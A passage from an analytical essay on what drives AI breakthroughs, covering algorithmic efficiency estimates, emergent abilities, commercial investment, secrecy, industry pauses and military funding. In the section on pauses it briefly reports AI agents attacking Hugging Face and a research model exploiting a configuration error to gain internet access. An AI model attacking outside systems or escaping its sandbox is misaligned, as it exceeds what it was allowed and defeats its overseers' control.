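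The two changes accounted for most of the estimated progress in all of these tests, so the conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes dominated is more reliable than any particular total. The Chinchilla figure is especially uncertain because nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's advice.

### Better data, and better use of compute

Better data may account for more of the progress than Gundlach's team could attribute to it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested small models trained with every combination of seven training recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text collections were worth a factor of 12 and newer recipes a factor of 3.7. Much of the best collections' advantage came from filtering, such as training a separate program to pick out the web pages most likely to improve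 a model.

Patel and Han's figure for the two gains together, 1.57 times a year, comes to about 15 times over six years. This is well below the 44 times (12 × 3.7) that independent gains would produce, so the two overlap, although Patel and Han regard them as mostly independent. Gundlach's team found a similar overlap in their ablations.

The estimates so far differ widely:

| Source | Evidence | Gain in efficiency per year |
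|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retrained image networks, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Published losses of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of language models | 6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |

Anson Ho, who led both studies under his name, gives his best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He puts the gain at about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike most estimates in the table, his includes everything done to a model after its main training run. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", which seems fair.

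The table also leaves out ideas that make larger training runs possible, because their value can't be measured in compute savings. As models grow, training runs become unstable, memory runs out, and thousands of chips have to work together. Patel and Han argue that much of the research on model design went into solving such problems. An invention that makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP possible may save no compute at 10¹⁹, yet the extra compute would be useless without it. In that case it makes little sense to divide credit for the result between the idea and scale.

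### What follows if ideas pay off only at scale

Measured progress in methods can continue for years without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers with two older designs, LSTMs and ordinary transformers. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over them grows with size. It shows no improvement over time when compared with ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage over them.

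Slower growth in compute would therefore probably slow progress in methods too. Forethought, a research group, estimates the size of this effect in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using the earlier version of Gundlach's paper. As training runs grew, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and most of that slower progress would still have come from the switch to transformers.

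Developers with small budgets also gain less from better methods. Gundlach's team estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods might be worth only a 20-fold increase in computing power. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved 32-fold in that time.

Ideas whose benefits grow with scale could produce surprises in two ways. Such an idea might look worthless, or even harmful, in the small experiments that researchers use to decide what to pursue. And if people discover it late, its effect arrives all at once. Forethought gives the example of a method that would triple efficiency today but might improve it a hundredfold if someone found it later, when training runs were larger. Similarly, AlexNet was a 1990s design that succeeded once Krizhevsky could train it at a thousand times the size.

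However, scale also makes good ideas easier to spot. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. Such an idea is therefore most likely to stay hidden if nobody with a large budget has tried it. Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that looked good in small models but failed in large ones.

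### Sudden abilities from smooth improvement

Scale can also surprise people without any new idea. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not which tasks the model will be able to do. As Ganguli and colleagues discussed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), loss falls smoothly as models grow, yet skill at a particular task can appear abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) collects many examples. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

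Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the test gives credit only when all ten digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, its chance of scoring is p¹⁰. Here is how that would look for five imaginary models, each larger than the last:

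| Model | Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |

On the all-or-nothing test, models A to C look almost useless and E looks like a breakthrough. A test that gave a mark for each digit would show the same ten-point gain from each model to the next. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many reported jumps became gradual improvements when they gave partial credit.

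This explains the jumps well, but it doesn't always make them predictable. Someone who needs the whole sum to be right will find E far more useful than C, regardless of their scores on single digits. To forecast that change, you would have to know that the task has ten parts, that all must succeed, and how often smaller models succeed at each. That's easy for sums but much harder for a task such as finding a proof, where nobody can list the steps beforehand.

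All-or-nothing success can also affect how well training works. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems that a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Model A would get a sum right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would have almost nothing to learn from, while model D would get about one in nine right. Forethought suggests that this kind of training works very poorly below a certain model size, although the evidence isn't conclusive. If so, a smooth improvement can make a new training method practical, and the jump that follows isn't just a result of how answers are scored.

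### Did progress speed up in 2024?

On the capability scale behind the ECI, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Taken alone, this near-doubling is weak evidence that progress accelerated, because the test Ho and colleagues used also found acceleration, on average, 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

A separate measure shows a similar change. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full period since 2019. In March 2026, METR corrected its estimates for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%.

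The ECI shows no sign of a second acceleration. Epoch AI estimated growth of about 15 points a year since April 2024 using data up to December 2025, and about 14 points a year since September 2024 using data up to September 2026.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 are the leading explanation for the change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on the ECI, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and a programming test called WeirdML, and checked which best predicted later results. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

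WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

The dates don't fit the explanation perfectly, because the estimated break in the ECI came in April 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. The break date may be imprecise. Developers were also making several changes at about the same time, including much heavier use of reinforcement learning, and these figures don't show how much each one contributed.

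Even if reasoning models explain most of the acceleration, they are hard to classify as either ideas or scale. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to letting models use more compute while they answer. Developers had to find a way to make that extra compute useful, and one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite says the gain from switching to reasoning models is about the same as from using ten times more compute in the main training run. But each answer from a reasoning model costs considerably more to produce.

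These measurements cover only part of what AI systems do. The three that show progress speeding up lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and laboratories have concentrated their training. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check. METR's measure has also reached its limit. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its May 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". Until METR has longer tasks, its chart can't show whether the pace has changed again.

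## Does commercial investment make new breakthroughs more likely?

Commercial investment probably makes new breakthroughs more likely, because it pays for larger experiments and more people to run them. Company laboratories produced four of the five breakthroughs counted earlier: AlphaGo, the transformer, GPT-3 and reasoning models. But most of the money goes into one family of methods, so it helps ideas outside that family much less. By late 2026 investors had also begun to doubt that they would earn the money back.

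### From one auction to $700 billion a year

After AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company with no products, so that a larger firm could buy it and hire them. Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021) describes the auction that followed. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu, and DeepMind, then a small London start-up. Google won with a bid of $44 million, according to Understanding AI, or nearly $15 million for each researcher.

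The cost of hiring leading researchers has since risen. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit in Frustration*. The deal also gave Google a licence to his start-up's technology.

Buildings and chips cost far more than people. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about three times their total for 2024. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

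The laboratories' own revenue has grown even faster, though from a much lower base. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in autumn 2026 before selling shares to the public. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The first two rows were calculated by subtracting the figures for later periods from the totals for longer ones.

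| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | | |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 131% | $1.7 billion loss |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 145% | $1.0 billion profit |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $0.6 billion loss |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94 billion of that is an accounting effect, recorded because notes that investors could exchange for its shares rose in value along with the company. Its largest operating expense was compute and infrastructure, at $18.8 billion out of a total of $34.5 billion.

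In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before Anthropic's slower third quarter, Todd writes that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Todd describes a cycle in which revenue pays for compute, which produces better models, which bring in more revenue. Few universities can take part in this cycle, and Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* credits companies with more than 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025.

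### What does the money buy?

Suppose a new idea costs $100 million to test properly and has a 2% chance of producing something worth $10 billion. The expected gain is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, so the test is worth paying for. But if rivals copy the idea within months and the inventor keeps only a fifth of its value, the expected gain falls to $40 million and the test loses money on average.

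A larger version of an existing model is a safer investment than a new idea because scaling laws let a company estimate the model's prediction error before training it. The company can therefore prefer the larger model even when the new idea would be worth more to the world. A bigger market weakens this preference. If the prize in the example grew to $100 billion, the inventor's one-fifth share would be worth $400 million on average, making the new idea profitable again.

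Laboratories spend heavily on experiments. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and training. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest may have gone to variations on known methods rather than new ideas, but the estimate can't separate the two.

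Money also raises the size of the largest experiments. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, give three growth rates for the past decade:

- Investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5 times a year.
- The compute that a dollar buys grew about 1.5 times a year.
- Methods became about 3 times as efficient each year.

Together, these three factors multiply effective compute by about 11 each year. If investment stopped growing, the other two would multiply it by 4.5. The slowdown could be larger than this, because the most valuable improvements in method seem to help mainly in large training runs.

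Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency largely to many small changes, whereas Gundlach's team traced most of the gains to two large ones. Investment helps in either case, because small changes require many people and many tests, and changes that only work at scale require someone who can afford a large run.

Money also helps when companies employ researchers and let them try ideas that might not work. This was Google's main contribution to the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), trained their largest network on eight GPUs in three and a half days, which plenty of universities could have paid for. GPT-3, by contrast, used a design that was already known, but hardly anyone outside a rich laboratory could have paid for its training run.

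The four breakthroughs from company laboratories aren't equally strong evidence that commercial investment makes breakthroughs more likely. Companies had hired many of the best researchers by then, and some of those people might have made the same discoveries elsewhere.

### Has the money narrowed the search?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether companies are steering the field towards a single approach. They used software to identify the topics of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv and measured how evenly research was spread across those topics. The diversity of topics had stopped growing in the years before their study. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and received more citations. Company researchers also concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data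 and compute.

The study predates ChatGPT and the spending that followed, so it can't show how narrow the field is now. It also counts topics rather than discoveries, and researchers who crowd into a productive area may well find more there than they would by spreading out. In 2012, however, most computer vision researchers were refining methods that had almost stopped improving.

The available chips can narrow the search too. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes cases where an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks were held back for decades by unsuitable hardware, then succeeded when GPUs arrived. Her example of an idea that may lose out this way is the capsule network, which Hinton worked on after AlexNet. It was meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, but it needs operations that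 chips designed for large matrix multiplications perform poorly.

Researchers run fewer tests on an idea that runs slowly, so it improves less, which gives chipmakers little reason to support it. The transformer benefited from the opposite process because it handles all the words in a training text at once, which suits a GPU better than an LSTM's word-by-word processing.

Contracts now extend this bias years ahead. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase and lease agreements worth $895.4 billion, roughly 25 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. Almost all of that is for compute and infrastructure, and about half of the total falls due by the end of 2030. CNN Chile notes that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and treats them as a single pool. Having four suppliers gives some protection against shortages, but all four sell chips built mainly for the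 same kind of calculation.

This makes a breakthrough less likely if it needs a very different machine. It does little harm to ideas that still consist mostly of matrix multiplication, and may help them, because their inventors can immediately use enormous amounts of existing hardware.

### Secrecy

AlexNet's ingredients were public, so two students could combine them. Google published the transformer too. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind began delaying some generative AI papers by six months, the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025).

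Anthropic made the same choice in autumn 2026, when it let METR study its rate of progress but removed details from the published report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish called the causes of its progress commercially sensitive and said publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to NDTV.

Secrecy slows the spread of ideas. Rivals spend time and compute rediscovering what someone else already knows, and outsiders can't combine an idea with their own if they have never heard of it. Rediscovery may be quick. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a method for training a comparable one. Researchers who change employers also take knowledge with them. It is harder to measure how many combinations of ideas secrecy has prevented.

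Secrecy also encourages novel research. In the example above, the long shot failed because rivals copied it too soon. A laboratory that can keep a discovery to itself for a year has more reason to look for one. The same secrecy means more advances surprise outsiders, whether or not it changes how many occur.

### Companies that bet on something else

Investors have put some money into other approaches. Three start-ups announced especially large sums in early 2026:

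| Company | Money announced | Claim | What its founders could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li | $1 billion | AI needs to understand three-dimensional space as well as text | Marble, a product that turns text or pictures into 3D scenes |
| AMI Labs, co-founded by Yann LeCun | $1.03 billion | AI should learn how the world behaves and use that to plan | No product, but earlier research at Meta |
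| Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver | $1.1 billion | AI can learn by trial and error, without human examples | No product, but Silver had led the work on AlphaGo |

LeCun's approach uses a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next in its surroundings, including the effects of an action. Video generators predict every pixel, but LeCun wants the model to predict an abstract summary so that it can ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves.

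The best public evidence for this comes from his former team at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. That is impressive with so little robot data, but the tasks were simple.

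Hooker co-founded another company, Adaption Labs, in 2025. It works on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from its mistakes after release, without expensive retraining. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed between training runs. Solving this problem could produce a large jump, but the company had no public results when it started.

When these start-ups raised their money, none had beaten mainstream language models on a major general benchmark. Google DeepMind is also exploring the alternatives. Its world model, Genie 3, generates surroundings that a user can move through.

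The three sums in the table total about $3.1 billion, which Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend in a day and a half. The alternatives therefore get a very small share of investment, but the absolute sum matters more for the chance of a breakthrough, because an idea needs enough money for a fair test, whatever share that is. AlexNet ran on two cards that cost about $1,000 together, and each of these start-ups has about a million times as much. Unusual ideas have rarely been so well funded, at least when someone famous proposes them.

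### Shortages and pauses

Even a laboratory with enough money can't always get compute when it wants it. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity, which costs considerably more than capacity under its long contracts. This spending was a main reason for its return to an operating loss. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that a shortage of electricity and higher borrowing costs are also slowing construction.

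Safety problems also interrupted some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The company paused one part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its later account, *Path to Astra*.

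On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. He argued that "an extra year or two" of safety work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported his proposal to place independent evaluators inside the laboratories. AI and chip shares fell worldwide, but chip shares recovered within about a week.

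OpenAI paused training again later that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed research systems, and they found several previously unknown flaws. It fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

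OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total and stopped only some of its work. Amodei had asked for something at least 15 times as long, at every leading laboratory. So far the pauses have delayed particular models but probably prevented no discoveries. They may even have moved some researchers to less familiar problems, such as how to monitor a model that is trying to escape.

Anthropic delayed training one powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A longer slowdown would have to overcome strong financial pressure. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if its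 rivals do, and that it expects to lose to them unless it uses AI to build better AI.

The contracts add to the pressure to keep training. Anthropic has committed to spending $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, an average of about $190 million a day. Much of the contracted capacity serves customers and would stay busy during a pause in training, but the rest would cost almost as much idle as in use.

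### What a crash would change

Investors reacted badly when the four large technology companies reported third-quarter results in late October 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost 13% of its value in one day. It had spent $9.1 billion more in the quarter than its operations brought in, and Amazon and Meta had also run short of cash, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling new shares, and Meta was considering raising up to $95 billion.

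Demand for AI was real, with Google's cloud revenue doubling in a year, and the companies barely changed their spending plans. But investors doubted that revenue would grow fast enough to justify the cost. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early November voters in the American midterm elections backed limits on data centres, and the Nasdaq share index fell into a correction, usually defined as a drop of 10% from a recent peak.

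On 19 November, Anthropic completed the largest stock-market listing ever, worth $81.3 billion, in the same week that the Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares were offered at $83 and closed at just over $97 on the first day. By early December, bonds issued by AI companies had been falling for two months, with data-centre debt hit hardest, according to *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (The News International, 2026).

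Anthropic could survive a bad year. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing raised roughly $79 billion more. This money would cover its commitments for the following twelve months three times over, but less than half of what it owes by the end of 2030. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders. Companies that build data centres with borrowed money are less able to withstand a bad year.

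A fall in investment would first affect breakthroughs that depend on ever-larger training runs, because nobody could pay for the next one. Start-ups with no revenue would probably suffer too, including those pursuing unusual ideas, since they depend on investors' patience. After the AI boom of the 1980s collapsed, funding stayed scarce for years.

Croucher (2026) argues in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that AI can thrive even if many of its backers lose money, and the history of AlexNet partly supports this. Investors disliked Nvidia's spending on CUDA, yet a few years later two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used it to train AlexNet, which changed the field. A crash would leave today's chips in place, and if renting them became cheaper, a small group with an unfashionable idea could afford many more than Krizhevsky had.

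## Does military and state competition make them more likely?

State competition can produce breakthroughs, but not reliably. Three of the ten robust jumps on AI Impacts' list came from armed forces: the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. In AI, the largest military attempt to force a breakthrough began in 1983, cost $1 billion and failed. By 2026 armed forces were buying most of their AI from companies, so state rivalry probably adds less to the chance of a breakthrough than commercial investment does.

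### How states can help or hinder discovery

A government can pay for research that has no market yet. A company may reject a promising but risky project because rivals would take most of the gain, but a government can count the gains to all of its companies. It can also tolerate more failure. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts the failure rate at DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, at perhaps 85%.

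Governments can also buy a product before anyone else wants it. In the early 1960s the US government bought almost every integrated circuit, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. Those orders paid for the factories and the manufacturing experience that later made chips cheap.

Fear of a rival can also persuade legislators to approve money they would otherwise refuse. But it doesn't help anyone choose which idea to fund, and a government that copies its rival's programme may also copy the rival's mistakes.

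Secrecy and fixed contract requirements, both common in military research, probably make discovery harder. Secrecy works best when the sponsor already knows whose knowledge it needs. AlexNet combined three lines of work that nobody had coordinated, and a secret project would have had to predict that it needed a graduate student skilled at programming gaming chips. A contractor who must deliver a stated result by a stated date has good reason to avoid methods that might fail.

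### The billion-dollar attempt of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. It was based on logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and had a staff of around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993) in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.

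The United States responded to the Japanese project within about a year. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for a new research programme, promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for defence. According to Roland and Shiman, many members of Congress found the Japanese project more alarming than the Soviet Union, and computer scientists used it to get more money. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme from 1983 to 1993.

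Much of the American programme depended on expert systems, which apply if-then rules that programmers collect from human specialists. Start-ups such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold tools for building them, and other companies sold computers designed to run them. DARPA hoped to create an expert system that could be adapted to any subject.

The programme had mixed results:

| Project | Aim | Result |
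|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | An army vehicle that finds its own way | DARPA cancelled it |
| Pilot's Associate | A computer assistant for air force pilots | It produced some useful parts before DARPA cancelled it |
| Battle management | Planning software for the navy | The navy got two working expert systems |
| General expert system | One reasoning program for many subjects | Only custom-built programs worked |
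| Speech and language | Programs that handle spoken and written language | They met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| Parallel computers | Many processors working on one problem | The machines worked but were very hard to program |

The land vehicle shows how fixed requirements can hinder a project. Its builder, the defence company Martin Marietta, had to demonstrate progress publicly. The vision software was easily confused by shadows, low sun and dirt on the road. One program assumed that the road was flat, another handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly.

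Martin Marietta therefore concentrated on whatever would pass the next demonstration. Its staff ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration. A subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a car park. University researchers were supposed to try new ideas on the vehicle, but it was rarely available.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked for their own vehicles, called Navlabs and built from Chevrolet vans, so that experiments could fail without embarrassing anyone. The first two were to cost less than $1.2 million together. The Navlabs stayed in use after the army project ended. In 1989 Carnegie Mellon's Dean Pomerleau published ALVINN, a small neural network that learned from examples to steer a Navlab along a road. Hardly anyone took it as a sign of what neural networks would do two decades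 later.

Budget cuts hit the programme in 1986 and 1987. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed at about the same time because ordinary workstations had caught up with them, and AI entered what people in the field call a "winter". DARPA moved its money towards faster computers for science and let Strategic Computing expire in June 1993 without announcing that it had failed. Thinking Machines, which made parallel computers and had depended heavily on DARPA's orders, filed for bankruptcy the next year.

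The Japanese project also failed commercially, though Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) credits it with advances in the theory of logic programming. According to Watkins's notes on a 1992 New York Times report, it also trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. Most of them must have worked outside its small central staff.

### Why more money didn't produce the leap

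Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that the time was not yet ripe for many of the programme's goals. A rough calculation supports this. DARPA's planners imagined computers that would carry out ten billion instructions a second. AlexNet's training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, so if one instruction did one operation, such a computer would have needed

5 × 10¹⁷ / 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

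or about 19 months, to train AlexNet once.

By the end of the programme, DARPA was aiming for a trillion operations a second. A machine that sustained this speed could have trained AlexNet in about six days, as long as Krizhevsky's two gaming cards took. The US government had computers of roughly that speed by the late 1990s, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and nobody had a million labelled photographs to train a network on. Even a sponsor who had picked the right method in 1983 would have waited many years for the computing power and data it needed.

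The method also mattered, because more money for expert systems paid for more hand-written rules, and the rules for one subject were little help with the next. Today's language models improve fairly predictably with more compute, which makes a repeat of the 1980s less likely. Still, in the 1980s more money, more companies and more practitioners were not enough to produce a breakthrough.

The spending produced useful results. DARPA's supporters claim that DART, a piece of planning software, helped American logistics in the 1991 Gulf War enough to repay everything the programme had spent on AI. The programme also helped to establish parallel computing, which neural networks now depend on.

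Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no financial support. But the web ran on the internet, which grew out of a network DARPA funded in the 1960s and 1970s. State funding may therefore produce its largest results long afterwards and in areas the sponsor didn't intend, which makes it hard to judge by its stated goals.

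### A prize instead of a plan

DARPA had more success with driverless vehicles when it stopped choosing the contractor. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, covered about 7.4 miles.

DARPA doubled the prize and ran the contest again in October 2005 on a different desert course of 132 miles. This time five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. Its software used laser measurements of the ground just ahead to learn what drivable ground looked like, then searched the camera image for similar ground further away.

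The contest's rules set the goal but left the method open, so teams could try unusual approaches at their own expense. The contest also gave every team the same public test, as ImageNet later did for image recognition. Companies hired many of the contestants, and Google's driverless car project began in 2009 with several of them.

Part of the improvement from 7.4 miles to 132 in 19 months came from fixing faults that had stopped promising vehicles early in the first race. The prizes covered only a small part of the real cost, since teams had sponsors and built on decades of earlier research. William Whittaker, whose laboratory had worked on the Navlabs in the 1980s, led the Carnegie Mellon teams that came second and third in 2005. The contest succeeded partly because Strategic Computing had paid for his earlier work.

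### Who leads now?

The American military is seeking much more money for AI. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for about $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from about $225 million a year earlier, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones*. The money would cover buying, training and maintenance as well as research. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports a further request of $29.5 billion for government-owned data centres and AI supercomputers.

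These are requests, and Congress decides what to grant. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended $1.07 trillion for the whole department, with drones among its priorities. The committee also criticised the military for being slow to buy new technology and argued that progress needs steady yearly funding instead of one-time sums. Steady funding matters even more for research that takes years to produce results than for buying drones.

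The two requests total $84.5 billion if they don't overlap, about 12% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. The share that pays for new ideas is probably much smaller. In *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026), a Pentagon budget official described the autonomous warfare group's job as "finding the best technology for us and working on integration", which mainly means buying technology rather than inventing it.

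The Pentagon buys its most advanced language models too. In 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in roughly $200 million a day.

A customer of that size has limited influence over what a laboratory studies. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work. Even so, Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

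The US government's Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump ordered in November 2025, is closer to the older tradition of state research. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI models for science and use them to plan experiments. The laboratories hold data that no company has, which could make new combinations possible. But the order itself provided no new money, and the department relies on private companies for much of the technology.

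China's spending is much harder to measure. Its government publishes a total for defence but no figure for military AI. A state-backed AI investment fund set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), but the state also funds AI through many other channels, including local governments, state banks and state-owned companies. Any precise comparison of Chinese and American military spending on AI is therefore a guess.

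### What the race model leaves out

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

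The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε faces a trade-off:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε.

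Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n).

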